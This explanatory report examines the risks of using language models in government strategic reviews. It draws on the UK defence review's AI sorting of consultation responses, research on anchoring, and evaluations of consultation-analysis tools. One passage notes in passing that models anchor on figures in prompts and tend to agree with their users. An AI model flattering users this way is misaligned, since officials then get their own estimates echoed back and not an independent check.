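# Risks of using language models in government strategic reviews

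## How a strategic review is made and where language models come in

A strategic review is a government exercise that sets long-term aims, priorities and resources in a field such as defence or national security. Many governments hold one after an election or a shock abroad, and ministers use the result for years afterwards to justify what they buy, whom they recruit and which commitments they drop. The work consists mostly of reading, arguing and writing. A team of officials, often with some outside reviewers, gathers evidence, decides what it means and writes a document for ministers to endorse. Some of these teams now use language models, which are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write on request.

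Strategic reviews conducted by people have a poor record. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the three people who led the UK's latest defence review, told MPs that every review in his working life had failed, generally within two years. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Strategic Defence Review* (2024), he said this was because reviewers had not foreseen what happened in the world and had left an enormous gap between ambition and money. A language model could make either problem more or less likely. It is fairer to compare reviews that use one with this record than with an ideal review.

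### The steps of a review

The UK's Strategic Defence Review, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, followed a fairly typical course. It began with terms of reference, a short document in which ministers set the question, the limits and who will answer it. In the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025* (2024), the Prime Minister commissioned the Defence Secretary to oversee the work and put three outsiders in charge of it: Lord Robertson, a former Defence Secretary and NATO secretary general; Barrons; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert who had advised American presidents. Ministers ruled out debate on the nuclear deterrent and NATO's central place, and required any plan to be affordable on the way to spending 2.5% of GDP on defence. An official can ask a language model to draft such a document, or to list the questions that earlier reviews covered and this one omits. Small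 changes of wording matter a good deal at this stage because everyone who works on the review later answers the question as written.

The review team then issues a call for evidence, inviting people outside the team to write in. The UK government opened its call on 28 August 2024 and closed it on 30 September. Anyone could respond to a list of set propositions through an online portal, writing up to 500 words on each. A big consultation brings in thousands of responses, and handling them is the most obvious use of language models in a review. The models can sort responses by theme, summarise each group and find every response that mentions a particular subject, such as ammunition stocks. Respondents can also use language models to write their responses.

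People who work from a machine's sorting can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver follows the satnav down a lane that ends in a river. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when a driver ignores the satnav because it was wrong once, and ends up in a traffic jam.

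The review team then has to assess the evidence on how threats will develop, the condition of the armed forces and costs. In the UK, the three reviewers shared this work with a Defence Review Team of six senior experts and a secretariat of about 20. The six experts included specialists in technology, industry and NATO, and a Treasury official. The secretariat included people from other departments and officers from allied countries. A review team can use a language model to condense long reports, suggest explanations for another state's behaviour or give a first numerical estimate of a risk.

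*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number or answer on later judgements, even when it carries no information. A shopper who sees a coat marked down from £400 to £200 thinks it cheap, even if nobody ever paid £400 for it. Intelligence analysts try to guard against this and other lapses with *structured analytic techniques*, written procedures that make them set out assumptions, evidence and alternatives. A couple looking for a house do something similar when they write down what they need and score every house against the list before either of them gets attached to one.

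The team uses the assessment to develop options, which in defence nearly always compete for the same money. Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) session that the main contest was between spending on making the forces ready now and spending on keeping pace with the technology of the 2030s and 2040s. Robertson had told MPs earlier that the team costed the issues at every stage. A language model can add options to the list with little effort, write the case for each, or check each against the terms of reference. The danger is that the list may leave out options, because a minister cannot choose one that nobody has put forward.

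Drafting took up a large part of the UK timetable. The reviewers finished a first draft on 20 December 2024, and Barrons counted about five solid drafts before publication, although the press had reported fourteen versions. He said many of the revisions improved the writing without changing the recommendations. Language models are good at this kind of editing and at producing first drafts, but somebody still has to notice when a new wording changes the policy.

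It is also good practice to have people who did not write the conclusions challenge them. In the UK case, some 35 expert panels did this in the autumn of 2024, before the drafting. Such challenge helps counter *groupthink*, the tendency of a group to agree without properly examining alternatives. A team can also use a language model as a critic. Junior officials may hold back criticism to protect their careers, a pressure that does not apply to a model.

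Officials put their advice and options to a minister in a paper called a ministerial submission. External reviewers have more direct access to ministers. Robertson's team met the Defence Secretary almost every week and saw the Prime Minister and the Chancellor several times. The text then went through the "write-round", in which other departments comment on a document before the government adopts it. Robertson told MPs that the Treasury had an influence at this point and that the last stage could have gone faster. Much of what language models do in this process is summarise documents. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a tool called Redbox, which summarises the policy recommendations in ministerial submissions and other documents and had more than 1,000 users across two central departments. A minister whose office uses such a tool may read an AI-generated summary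 of a paper that officials also used AI to write.

The last step is publication. John Healey, the Defence Secretary, laid the 130-page review before the House of Commons on 2 June 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The government accepted all 62 recommendations. Officials can use language models at this stage for press lines and briefing notes, and many readers will first learn about the review from a chatbot's summary.

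### AI in the UK Strategic Defence Review

On 15 October 2024, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, confirmed that the government was using AI on the responses, in reply to a question from the Conservative MP James Cartlidge. The government had not announced this, but journalists were already discussing it on 12 October. According to Pollard's answers, reported by Allison in the UK Defence Journal, over 1,700 individuals and organisations had sent more than 8,000 responses to 23 propositions, totalling more than 2.2 million words. The respondents included serving soldiers, arms companies, academics, members of the public and allied governments. Pollard said AI was helping the team "comprehend and analyse" this material and that only the three reviewers made decisions on drafting.

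When Pollard was asked in a follow-up question whether a human would initially read every response in full, he did not say yes or no. He replied that AI aided the reviewing and analysis, did not replace human involvement, and helped the team concentrate on tasks such as detailed reading (Parallel Parliament, *Strategic Defence Review*, 2024). Robertson gave more detail to the Commons committee that December. He said the team had used "a couple of these tools" to sort the responses because reading every one would take years. The reviewers, he said, had read everything that came from inside the ministry and "quite a substantial number" of the rest. In July 2025 he told the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that all 8,000 responses had received "due consideration" and that without AI the team would still be reading (*Strategic Defence Review 2025*, 2025, uncorrected transcript).

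These statements don't make clear whether anyone read each response. They also overstate how hard that would have been. The 2.2 million words average about 275 per response. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in a little over 150 hours, or roughly four working weeks, and a secretariat of 20 could have split the work and finished in a day or two. Comparing and grouping 8,000 texts by hand takes much longer than reading them, and a team with a draft due before Christmas had reason to want help with that. But people could easily have read every response while a machine did the sorting, and a minister who had arranged this could have confirmed that each one was read.

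The name of the tool took longer to obtain. The ministry declined to give it to the trade press in October, Army Technology reported. When asked in Parliament which company had the contract, Pollard did not name one. He said the ministry had contracted under an exemption in the defence procurement rules for research and development; Parallel Parliament also carries his answer. According to Army Technology (2024), the review's secretariat refused a request under the Freedom of Information Act to disclose the program, its owner or the value of the contract. It cited exemptions that cover information due for later publication, defence, and commercial interests, and argued that release would probably harm "current and future strategy development and operational capability".

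On 3 June 2025, the day after the review came out, Oxford Dynamics, a small British company, identified itself on LinkedIn as the supplier. The tool was its AVIS platform (A Very Intelligent System). DSEI's *SME plays major role in delivering UK's Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a trade-fair news report, calls this the first use of AI in developing a UK defence strategy. One decent argument for silence while the consultation was open was that respondents who knew how the tool filtered submissions could write theirs to suit it. But the call for evidence had already closed when the secretariat refused the request. The claim about operational capability looks weak given how soon the company could advertise the work.

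Edward Jackson, the company's co-founder, said AVIS offered summarisation, search and clustering, which means grouping texts with similar content. Palantir, the American data company, supplied the infrastructure. Jackson did not name the underlying model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work a language model did and how much older statistical methods did. He also claimed that users could trace every conclusion AVIS delivered back to its source material. A reader who doubts a line in a summary could then check the responses behind it. But tracing would not reveal a minority argument that the summary left out, and Jackson gave no figure for how often such omissions happened.

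Critics had worried about both the quality of the analysis and its security. The Spectator's *Should the MoD be using AI for our defence strategy?* (2024) collected their complaints. They said that defence writing is full of jargon, and that it was unclear how anyone had tested the software on it or screened the software for hidden bias. One industry figure feared a "glorified word cloud". Others said that some contributors had already filled their responses with phrases they expected the filter to pick out. The magazine also questioned the ministry's promise that civil servants would oversee the process. It argued that if there were too many responses for people to read, a few officials could not check the software's work, and that if they could check it, there was no need to automate. Officials can, however, read a random sample of responses and compare them with the software's output,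 which takes far less time than reading everything. Pollard mentions no such check in any of his answers.

Gathering thousands of responses from serving officers, manufacturers and allies in one searchable place raised a security concern. The collection is a better target than the same texts scattered across inboxes, and items that are harmless individually can be revealing when combined. The secretariat told Army Technology that the tool ran in a segregated cloud, such as a virtual private cloud, isolated from external networks and from the ministry's other systems. Jackson called the environment "air-gapped". Strictly, an air gap means that no network connection exists, whereas a virtual private cloud is a section of a cloud provider's machines that software separates from the rest. Either would make it harder for an outside hacker to get in.

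Neither deals with the supplier, which must be given access. Parallel Parliament records that when Pollard was asked whether the software came from UK programmers down to the lowest subcontract, he said only that several technology providers were supporting the review under rigorous data controls. Unease about Palantir extends beyond this review. In The Nerve's *‘It beggars belief’*, defence ministry sources said the company's role at the heart of government threatens national security, and experts argued that state ownership of the data is little reassurance if a contractor can build its own picture from it.

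There is no public account of how the tool's output affected the review's conclusions. The Defence Secretary's foreword to the UK government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) gives the number of responses and says that contributors' views appear throughout the report, but it does not connect any recommendation to a theme that AVIS found. Grace Cassy, the technology expert on the Defence Review Team, described what had shaped the team's thinking in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025). She discusses Ukraine, the shift in American priorities and the six and a half years it takes on average to procure anything costing over £20 million, but does not mention the AI tool.

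The sorting may have mattered little. The reviewers had decades of experience, access to any secret they asked for and, by the published count, nearly 50 meetings with senior military figures, all of which may have outweighed anything in the portal. But the sorting may also have influenced which responses the reviewers and panels took seriously without their being able to notice, since a person who works from a list of themes does not see the themes left off it. Finding out which happened would require the summaries, a record of who received them, and a human reading of some of the same responses. A review team that expects to face this question has to keep that material from the first day.

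### How common such use is by late 2026

The defence review was an early case of using language models this way, and it looks less unusual now. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, report that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents. Their methods range from typing into a chat window to running a script that sends a whole archive to a commercial model. Turobov and Coyle tried four such methods on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them, so the choice is left to the officials who are accountable for the result.

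Ministers' descriptions of the practice have broadened too. In April 2025, in an answer about letters, Pollard said that defence officials might use approved language models for background research and editing, but that officials drafted all ministerial correspondence (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2025). A year later, in answer to an MP's question about policy and legislation, he said that officials may use the models to help draft both, but remain responsible for the final text (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The two questions differed, so the answers do not prove that the rules changed. The ministry cannot say how often officials use the models this way because it keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026).

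There is no official count, so The Telegraph ran 260 policy documents that UK departments had published over four months through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian news site's report of the findings, put the share of material that was AI-generated or AI-assisted at 7%. One Ministry of Defence document from the previous month scored 85%, and some from the Foreign Office and the environment ministry scored above 70%.

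The detector looks for patterns of wording. Pangram says its software cuts a document into segments and scores each one, so 85% means roughly that 85% of the text has the patterns typical of a language model. The company puts its rate of false alarms at about 1 in 10,000. If the Telegraph's 7% refers to whole documents, it means about 18 of them, and at Pangram's rate a batch of 260 human-written documents would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing any false alarms. False alarms could explain all 18 only if government prose set off the detector several hundred times as often as the company's average. That is unlikely but possible, because Pangram advises against testing bullet-point lists and template-based writing, and departments publish plenty of both.

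Detection can also miss the use of a model, since an official who thoroughly rewrites a machine's draft may leave nothing to detect. A high score doesn't show whether an official dictated the argument and had a model tidy it or asked the model what to think. The method measures only the final wording, so a team that let a model sort the evidence, suggest the options and estimate the risks would score zero if it wrote every sentence itself.

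AI use has spread similarly in parliaments. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that researchers found AI-assisted content in 243 of around 4,200 Westminster motions, close to 6%, and that none of the politicians had disclosed it; in Sweden the share was nearly 10% for the 2025–26 session. An Economist analysis, published in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), estimated that speakers in UK parliamentary debates had drafted about one word in ten with AI. These figures don't cover strategic reviews, but some of the same people later question ministers about those reviews.

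Other defence ministries have given staff access to general-purpose assistants. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence, replying to an official information request, said it was updating its AI policy after the introduction of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot Chat. The United States has gone further. In Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026), a British MP asked about the addition of the chatbot Grok, alongside Google's generative AI, to every US Department of War network, including classified ones. Pollard did not dispute this description and said that how the department managed its systems was a matter for the Americans. Neither case is evidence that a model has shaped a strategy, but an official facing a deadline can now use one without a special contract of the kind the UK review had.

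The leaders of the CIA, the American foreign intelligence agency, have announced plans to build AI assistants into its analytic platforms, according to *Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis*, a blog post by William Keenan, a retired intelligence analyst who served at NATO and the Pentagon. The assistants will help draft judgements, test conclusions, triage data and flag trends for human review. Keenan writes that the agency has already run hundreds of AI projects and produced at least one intelligence product with AI assistance. He expects real gains in speed and in picking out faint signals from a mass of reporting. But he fears that where the human analysis is shallow or under political pressure, the model will make errors in that analysis look more authoritative and carry them to decision-makers faster. The plan also has the same assistant help with both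 drafting and testing, so if an analyst relies on it for both, the test may miss the same problems as the draft.

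## Setting the question and making the first estimates

If an official opens a review by asking a language model to outline the problem or roughly estimate the cost of a new capability, the team has an answer before anyone has read the evidence. The model's figure can anchor later estimates, and its outline can become a frame, whose wording limits which answers the team considers.

Suppose ministers want to protect air bases from missile attack, and the first question in the model's outline is how many interceptor missiles to buy. If the outline also gives a figure of 400, the team's estimate may end up closer to 400 than it otherwise would. Good data on interceptors can correct this anchoring. But the question also leaves out concrete shelters, decoys and spreading the aircraft over more airfields, so nobody costs them, and better data on interceptors will not correct that omission.

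### How wording changes choices

Psychologists have mostly studied a narrower kind of framing, in which people choose between the same options under different descriptions. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) put six standard choices to 1,648 people through a chatbot. One choice gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes, and another presented one way of dividing a budget as the existing arrangement. Overall, people's choices shifted with the description, and they tended to favour whatever the chatbot presented as the status quo. Some of these shifts were larger when people first had a demanding conversation in which they had to keep track of several musicians' fees and ratings. An official forty messages into a session on the size of the army has a similar amount to keep track of.

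The participants could see all their options, so the experiment does not show that a frame stops people from thinking of others. There is less evidence for that stronger claim, although a team seems unlikely to estimate the cost of an option that its question excludes.

Ministers deliberately set part of the frame for the UK review when they ruled out debate on the nuclear deterrent, and they answer to Parliament for that. Nobody is accountable for a model's outline unless an official knowingly adopts it. As a quick precaution, two or three officials can write the question in their own words first, then ask the model for several rival versions and check what each one excludes. The model may well widen the frame when used in this order, since it can produce ten versions of a question in the time an official needs for one.

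### How a first number pulls later ones

In the founding experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100 (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). They asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for a best guess of the percentage. The group that saw 10 gave a median guess of 25, and the group that saw 65 gave a median guess of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

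The anchoring index expresses the strength of this pull. It divides the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 = 0.36

An anchoring index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and 1 means that their answers moved with it one for one. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a calibration group, which makes its estimates without seeing an anchor, so that researchers can measure how far the anchor moved other people's estimates. A review team that shows everyone the model's figure at the outset has no such group and can't measure the figure's effect this way.

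People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students shown 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those shown the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. They thought a similar error makes plans look safer than they are. Most people preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with a 90% chance each time, than on a single 50% chance, although the run of seven succeeds only 48% of the time. If a model gives each of seven stages in a procurement a 90% chance of finishing on time, a reader may conclude that the whole programme's chance is close to 90%.

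Expertise gives little protection against an arbitrary first number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested lawyers in two separate experiments, which Englich (2006) describes in *Blind or Biased?*. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. It came with a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation, and they were told that this number was random. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the experimenters had loaded to give the same two numbers. Only the junior lawyers threw dice, although people often retell the study as one in which judges did. Of these junior lawyers, 79% called the result irrelevant to their decision. Both groups gave higher sentences when the demand was nine months.

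Englich adds that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling surer of their judgements. In an earlier experiment, judges also followed a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student. Their position is closer to that of an official who takes a cost figure from a general-purpose chatbot.

Anchoring has replicated well, unlike some of psychology's other famous findings. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* retested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.83 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions and stays large after a correction for unpublished failures. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the number is random or people meet it only in passing, but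 neither is true of a model's cost figure.

Some extensions of the theory have failed. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a research network's atlas of replications, records two large attempts that found no anchoring effect from numbers shown too briefly for people to notice. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* covers repeats of some well-known experiments in which warning people about the effect beforehand did not help them resist it. A slide about anchoring in the team's induction pack is therefore unlikely to help much.

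### Why anchoring happens

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring, and the explanations suggest different remedies. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little because they stop too soon, in which case more time should help. On the selective accessibility account, asking whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, so a team should look for facts that don't. Others argue that people treat a number as a hint because speakers don't normally mention irrelevant ones. The dice results are evidence against this being the whole explanation, since people were influenced by numbers they believed were random.

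The simplest account of anchoring, numeric priming, is that a number people have just seen comes readily to mind, whatever it measured. This doesn't easily explain why a number's effect on estimates depends on what the number measures. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes instead that an anchor makes answers far from it feel extreme, and that people avoid answers that feel extreme.

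Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four experiments with 898 people to test the prediction that less time strengthens anchoring. It did not in any of them. The first experiment was a weak test because people with and without a time limit both spent roughly nine seconds on each question. Those with a two-minute limit answered 12 to 17 questions, and those without one answered about 30 in four and a half minutes. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current adjustment model but still expect some version of it to prove the best explanation, and they regard selective accessibility as already refuted.

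The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which had 1,968 participants, also fit selective accessibility poorly and adjustment better. Mental load strengthened the anchoring effect, and exercises designed to counter the bias weakened it. A page break between the number and the estimate made little or no difference, so a team cannot count on a pause or a page break to stop a figure from influencing people's estimates. It is safer to withhold the figure until people have written down their own estimates.

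### Judging before or after the machine

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this order on 240 trainee teachers in China. One group read 12 classroom scenarios, chose a teaching plan and a reason for each, then saw an AI recommendation and chose again. A second group saw the recommendation before making any choice. A third group worked without AI. Half the recommendations were wrong, though Yan had written them to sound as professional as the rest.

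When the advice was wrong, the people who had judged first got 53.5% of answers right, against 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When it was right, the scores were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference well within chance. Judging first therefore gained about 16 points on bad advice and lost 1 on good advice, so on those figures it improves overall accuracy if more than about one recommendation in 17 is wrong. The loss on good advice could be larger, because the study was too small to measure it precisely. At the unfavourable end of the margin of error, the loss is roughly 12 points, and judging first would then improve overall accuracy only if the advice were wrong more than two times in five. The procedures also differed in more than their order, since only the people who saw the advice first got a prompt to reread the scenario.

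Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system. One group judged each case before seeing the system's assessment, and the other judged after seeing it. On the one case where the system was wrong, 66.2% of the first group were accurate, compared with 36.8% of the second. On the two cases where it was right, 35.1% of the first group got both right, compared with 63.2% of the second. The first group's figures use its answers from before it saw the assessment. The differences show how strongly the assessment influenced the second group, both when it was wrong and when it was right.

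The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own judgements. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The group that saw the assessment from the start scored 34.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing down a judgement first therefore gave little protection once people could change it. A review team should keep the first estimates and report them beside the revised ones.

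Making an estimate before seeing the AI's may add little time. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, and those who had to commit to a provisional decision before seeing the AI's took no longer than the others. They rated the AI as less useful, though, which may tempt people to drop the practice. Estimating a weapon's cost takes far longer than reading an X-ray, so a full independent estimate would add considerable time, but a rough figure with a few lines of reasoning takes perhaps twenty minutes.

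If even that is too much, officials can at least read the evidence before they ask for a number. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw an anchor figure before the background material moved on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for people who read the background first. The reported effect size does not match the averages and spreads, so the exact strength of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the other experiments.

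Officials can also ask the model for evidence on each possibility instead of an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two designs with 290 people. Those who received recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. They were as accurate as those who received evidence, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

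### Anchors in the prompt

Language models also anchor on figures in the prompt, so asking one for an independent check may not correct a team's own anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel-of-fortune question with six small open models and measured the probability that each gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. Because the question is famous and might have been in the models' training data, he also asked about Asian and French-speaking countries and used other pairs of anchors. The higher anchor usually raised the answers, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

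All six models are tiny and old by the standards of late 2026. Valencia-Clavijo also cites work by Lou and Sun, who found anchoring in the larger GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had limited success in removing it with prompt instructions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes Owusu and Feldman's finding that a model with low confidence in its answer remains open to anchoring even when the answer is right, whereas a confidently wrong model can resist it. This bears on cost forecasts because a model ought to have low confidence about the price of a system that nobody has built yet. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) extends the problem to models that grade other work, where an earlier score in the prompt compromises the independence of the new one.

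An official who types "we think this will cost about £2 billion, does that look right?" is not getting a second opinion, because models tend to anchor on figures they are given and to agree with their users. The official should open a new conversation and leave out the figure and any draft that contains it. A team can also measure how strongly anchoring affects the model it uses. It asks for the same estimate in several new conversations, mentions £1 billion in half of them and £6 billion in the rest, and calculates the index. This takes under an hour and is more useful than published results on models the ministry does not use.

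### A worked example

Suppose five officials have to estimate the ten-year cost of a new air defence system. On their own, they would give figures between £2.9 billion and £7 billion, with a median of £4 billion. Before they start, someone circulates a model's estimate of £2 billion. If that figure influences them as strongly as the number on the wheel influenced Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, each official's estimate moves 36% of the way towards £2 billion. The cost figures are invented, and real people would not all move by the same proportion.

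| Official | Sealed estimate, made first (£bn) | Estimate after seeing £2bn (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| D | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| E | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Median | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The median falls by about £700 million. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also shrinks by more than a third, so the officials seem to agree more than they do and may give ministers too narrow a range. Official E may have counted the crews and spare missiles that the others forgot. A chair who sees 7.0 beside a median of 4.0 will probably ask why, but is less likely to question a figure of 5.2.

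For the left-hand column, the team needs sealed estimates. Each official writes down a best guess, low and high bounds, and the main reasons, and gives them to the secretary before anyone consults the model. The secretary then reveals all the estimates together, including the model's, and officials may revise theirs. Tversky and Kahneman report studies in which ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time missed it about 30% of the time, partly because people anchored on their best guess. Asking for the bounds before the best guess may help.

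### When a model's figure should move people

A model's estimate may reflect thousands of published budgets and audit reports, whereas a wheel of fortune carries no information about African countries. A team that ignored the model's estimate would be discarding evidence, and some of what looks like anchoring in the table could be sensible learning. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that less informative anchors influenced estimates less, so people do make some allowance for how informative an anchor is.

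How far people should move towards the model's estimate depends on how accurate each estimate is. If neither the team nor the model leans systematically high or low, and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, the average squared error. When the two are equally accurate, the team should take the average of the two estimates. When the model's typical error is twice the team's, its variance is four times as large and its estimate should get a weight of one fifth. In the example, that weight gives £3.6 billion, compared with the £3.3 billion that anchoring produced.

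Experts may not get these weights right by instinct. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate from a tissue sample, then revised it after seeing an AI's figure. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure. Under time pressure, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight they gave their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, although the AI was no more accurate than before.

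The formula needs a track record, which a review team rarely has for a model's cost estimates. The team can build a rough one by asking the model to estimate the cost of past programmes whose final costs became public after its training ended. The team should also ask the model to show its working, because if the model and the officials both started from the same manufacturer's press release, their agreement adds very little. If the answer changes from £2 billion to £5 billion when an official rewords the question, the model's figure deserves little weight whatever its source.

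A team with sealed estimates can make all these checks and, if the results are good, revise its estimates a long way towards the model's. Without sealed estimates, it has only a mix of its own judgement and the model's, and nobody can work out how much came from each. Sealing every number in a review would waste time, but it is worth doing for the few that will decide between options.

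## Reading and summarising the responses

When a call for evidence closes, the review team has to reduce thousands of responses to something its members can read and argue about. Analysts usually group the responses by theme, a label that covers similar points from many responses. They agree a list of themes, note which ones each response raises, and count how many responses raise each theme.

Two British government tools, Consult and CAT, now use language models to do most of this work. Government engineers built Consult, and DSIT's *Consult*, the science ministry's official record of the tool, describes it step by step. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers CAT. The defence review used a different tool, AVIS, so the test results for Consult and CAT are only a rough guide to how well AVIS served the reviewers.

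### From responses to a ranked list

The tools first generate themes by splitting the responses into batches and using a model to identify the main themes in each. Before this, Consult adds background from the consultation document to the question, then sorts responses by whether they agree with the proposal, so that each batch contains only one side's responses. CAT goes over the same responses several times in different random orders and pools the results, because a response's position can affect how well the model reads it. People already influence the themes at this stage, because they supply the background and decide how broad or narrow a theme should be.

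The batches produce overlapping lists of themes, which a model then merges. If three batches of defence responses yield "shell stocks", "missile stocks" and "factories can't replace what we fire", the model might put them all under "munitions supply", even though the point about factories calls for a different remedy from the other two. Consult also rewrites themes in neutral language, so "the army is too small" might become "size of the army". A count of that theme doesn't show which way respondents leaned, although Consult records agreement and disagreement separately.

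Turobov and Coyle show how much depends on how the results are merged. They used 63 United Nations documents about AI, dated from 2017 to 2024, which five experts analysed by hand. A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics with no supporting quotations. A customised version of GPT-4, working from a written protocol, returned 713 codes, or short labels for individual passages, each tied to a quotation. The researchers built 12 themes from these codes. Finally, a script sent each document separately to a GPT model, which returned 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes. The researchers cut the 57 themes to nine in two further passes, using criteria they had written themselves, and checked the remaining themes against the codes and quotations.

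All four methods covered the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts caught things that the models missed, including implicit relationships and unstated assumptions. The customised GPT-4 sometimes produced spurious output and did not always follow its instructions. Turobov and Coyle still recommend it as the default, with analysts developing the themes, because it worked at scale and provided quotations that anyone could check. They also point out that whoever writes the criteria for merging themes decides which themes exist. A review team should keep those criteria and the list of themes from before the merge.

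Officials then edit the merged list and can rename, split, drop or add themes. Once they approve it, a model compares every response with the list and assigns the themes it finds. CAT does this several times and keeps a theme for a response only if a majority of the runs assign it. This step cannot record a point that the approved list doesn't cover.

The tool then counts the themes and ranks them. This treats the number of people who made a point as a measure of its importance, which is reasonable for finding out what the public wants, but less so for finding out whether a radar works. The Department for Transport encourages its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage, because people choose whether to respond and don't represent the public. CAT gives a margin of error for each count, but this covers only how the count might vary with a different set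 of respondents, not the tool's misreadings.

### The F1 score

Evaluators test a tool by comparing its labels with a person's. They usually report the agreement as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both wrong and missed labels.

Take a response in which a reviewer finds four themes: ammunition stocks, housing, recruitment and cyber defence. The tool assigns three: ammunition stocks, housing and drones. Two of the tool's three labels match the reviewer's, so its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 0.67. It found two of the reviewer's four themes, so its recall, the share of the right labels that it found, is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that leans towards the lower figure:

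F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.50) ÷ (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

The evaluators score each response in this way and average the results. A label counts as right if it matches the reviewer's, but the reviewer may be wrong. The score also weights every theme equally. A tool that labels 99 responses perfectly and misses the only theme in the hundredth averages 0.99, whether that last response complained about parking or warned that a missile can't hit its target.

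### How the tools performed

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the responses between them, checked the themes Consult had assigned to each and corrected them where necessary. They changed nothing in 60% of cases, and the F1 score was 0.76. The median check took 23 seconds.

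The corrections changed the rankings little overall, but the two most common themes swapped places on one of the six questions. Consult had put one theme ahead by 318 to 277, and after the corrections it was behind by 329 to 250.

Points outside the list were a bigger problem. Consult and the officials could both label a response "Other" when no theme fitted. Consult did so 47 times and the officials 793 times. Some of the officials' labels were slips, or a way to record a negative tone, but others marked points missing from the list. The officials had reworked the list before approving it, and they later found that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of what they marked as "Other". They advised other departments to change the tool's themes less.

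The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, is a closer parallel to a strategic review. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted the commission's 50,000 or so responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also reports that Consult matched at least one group almost 83% of the time, whereas the groups matched each other 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one.

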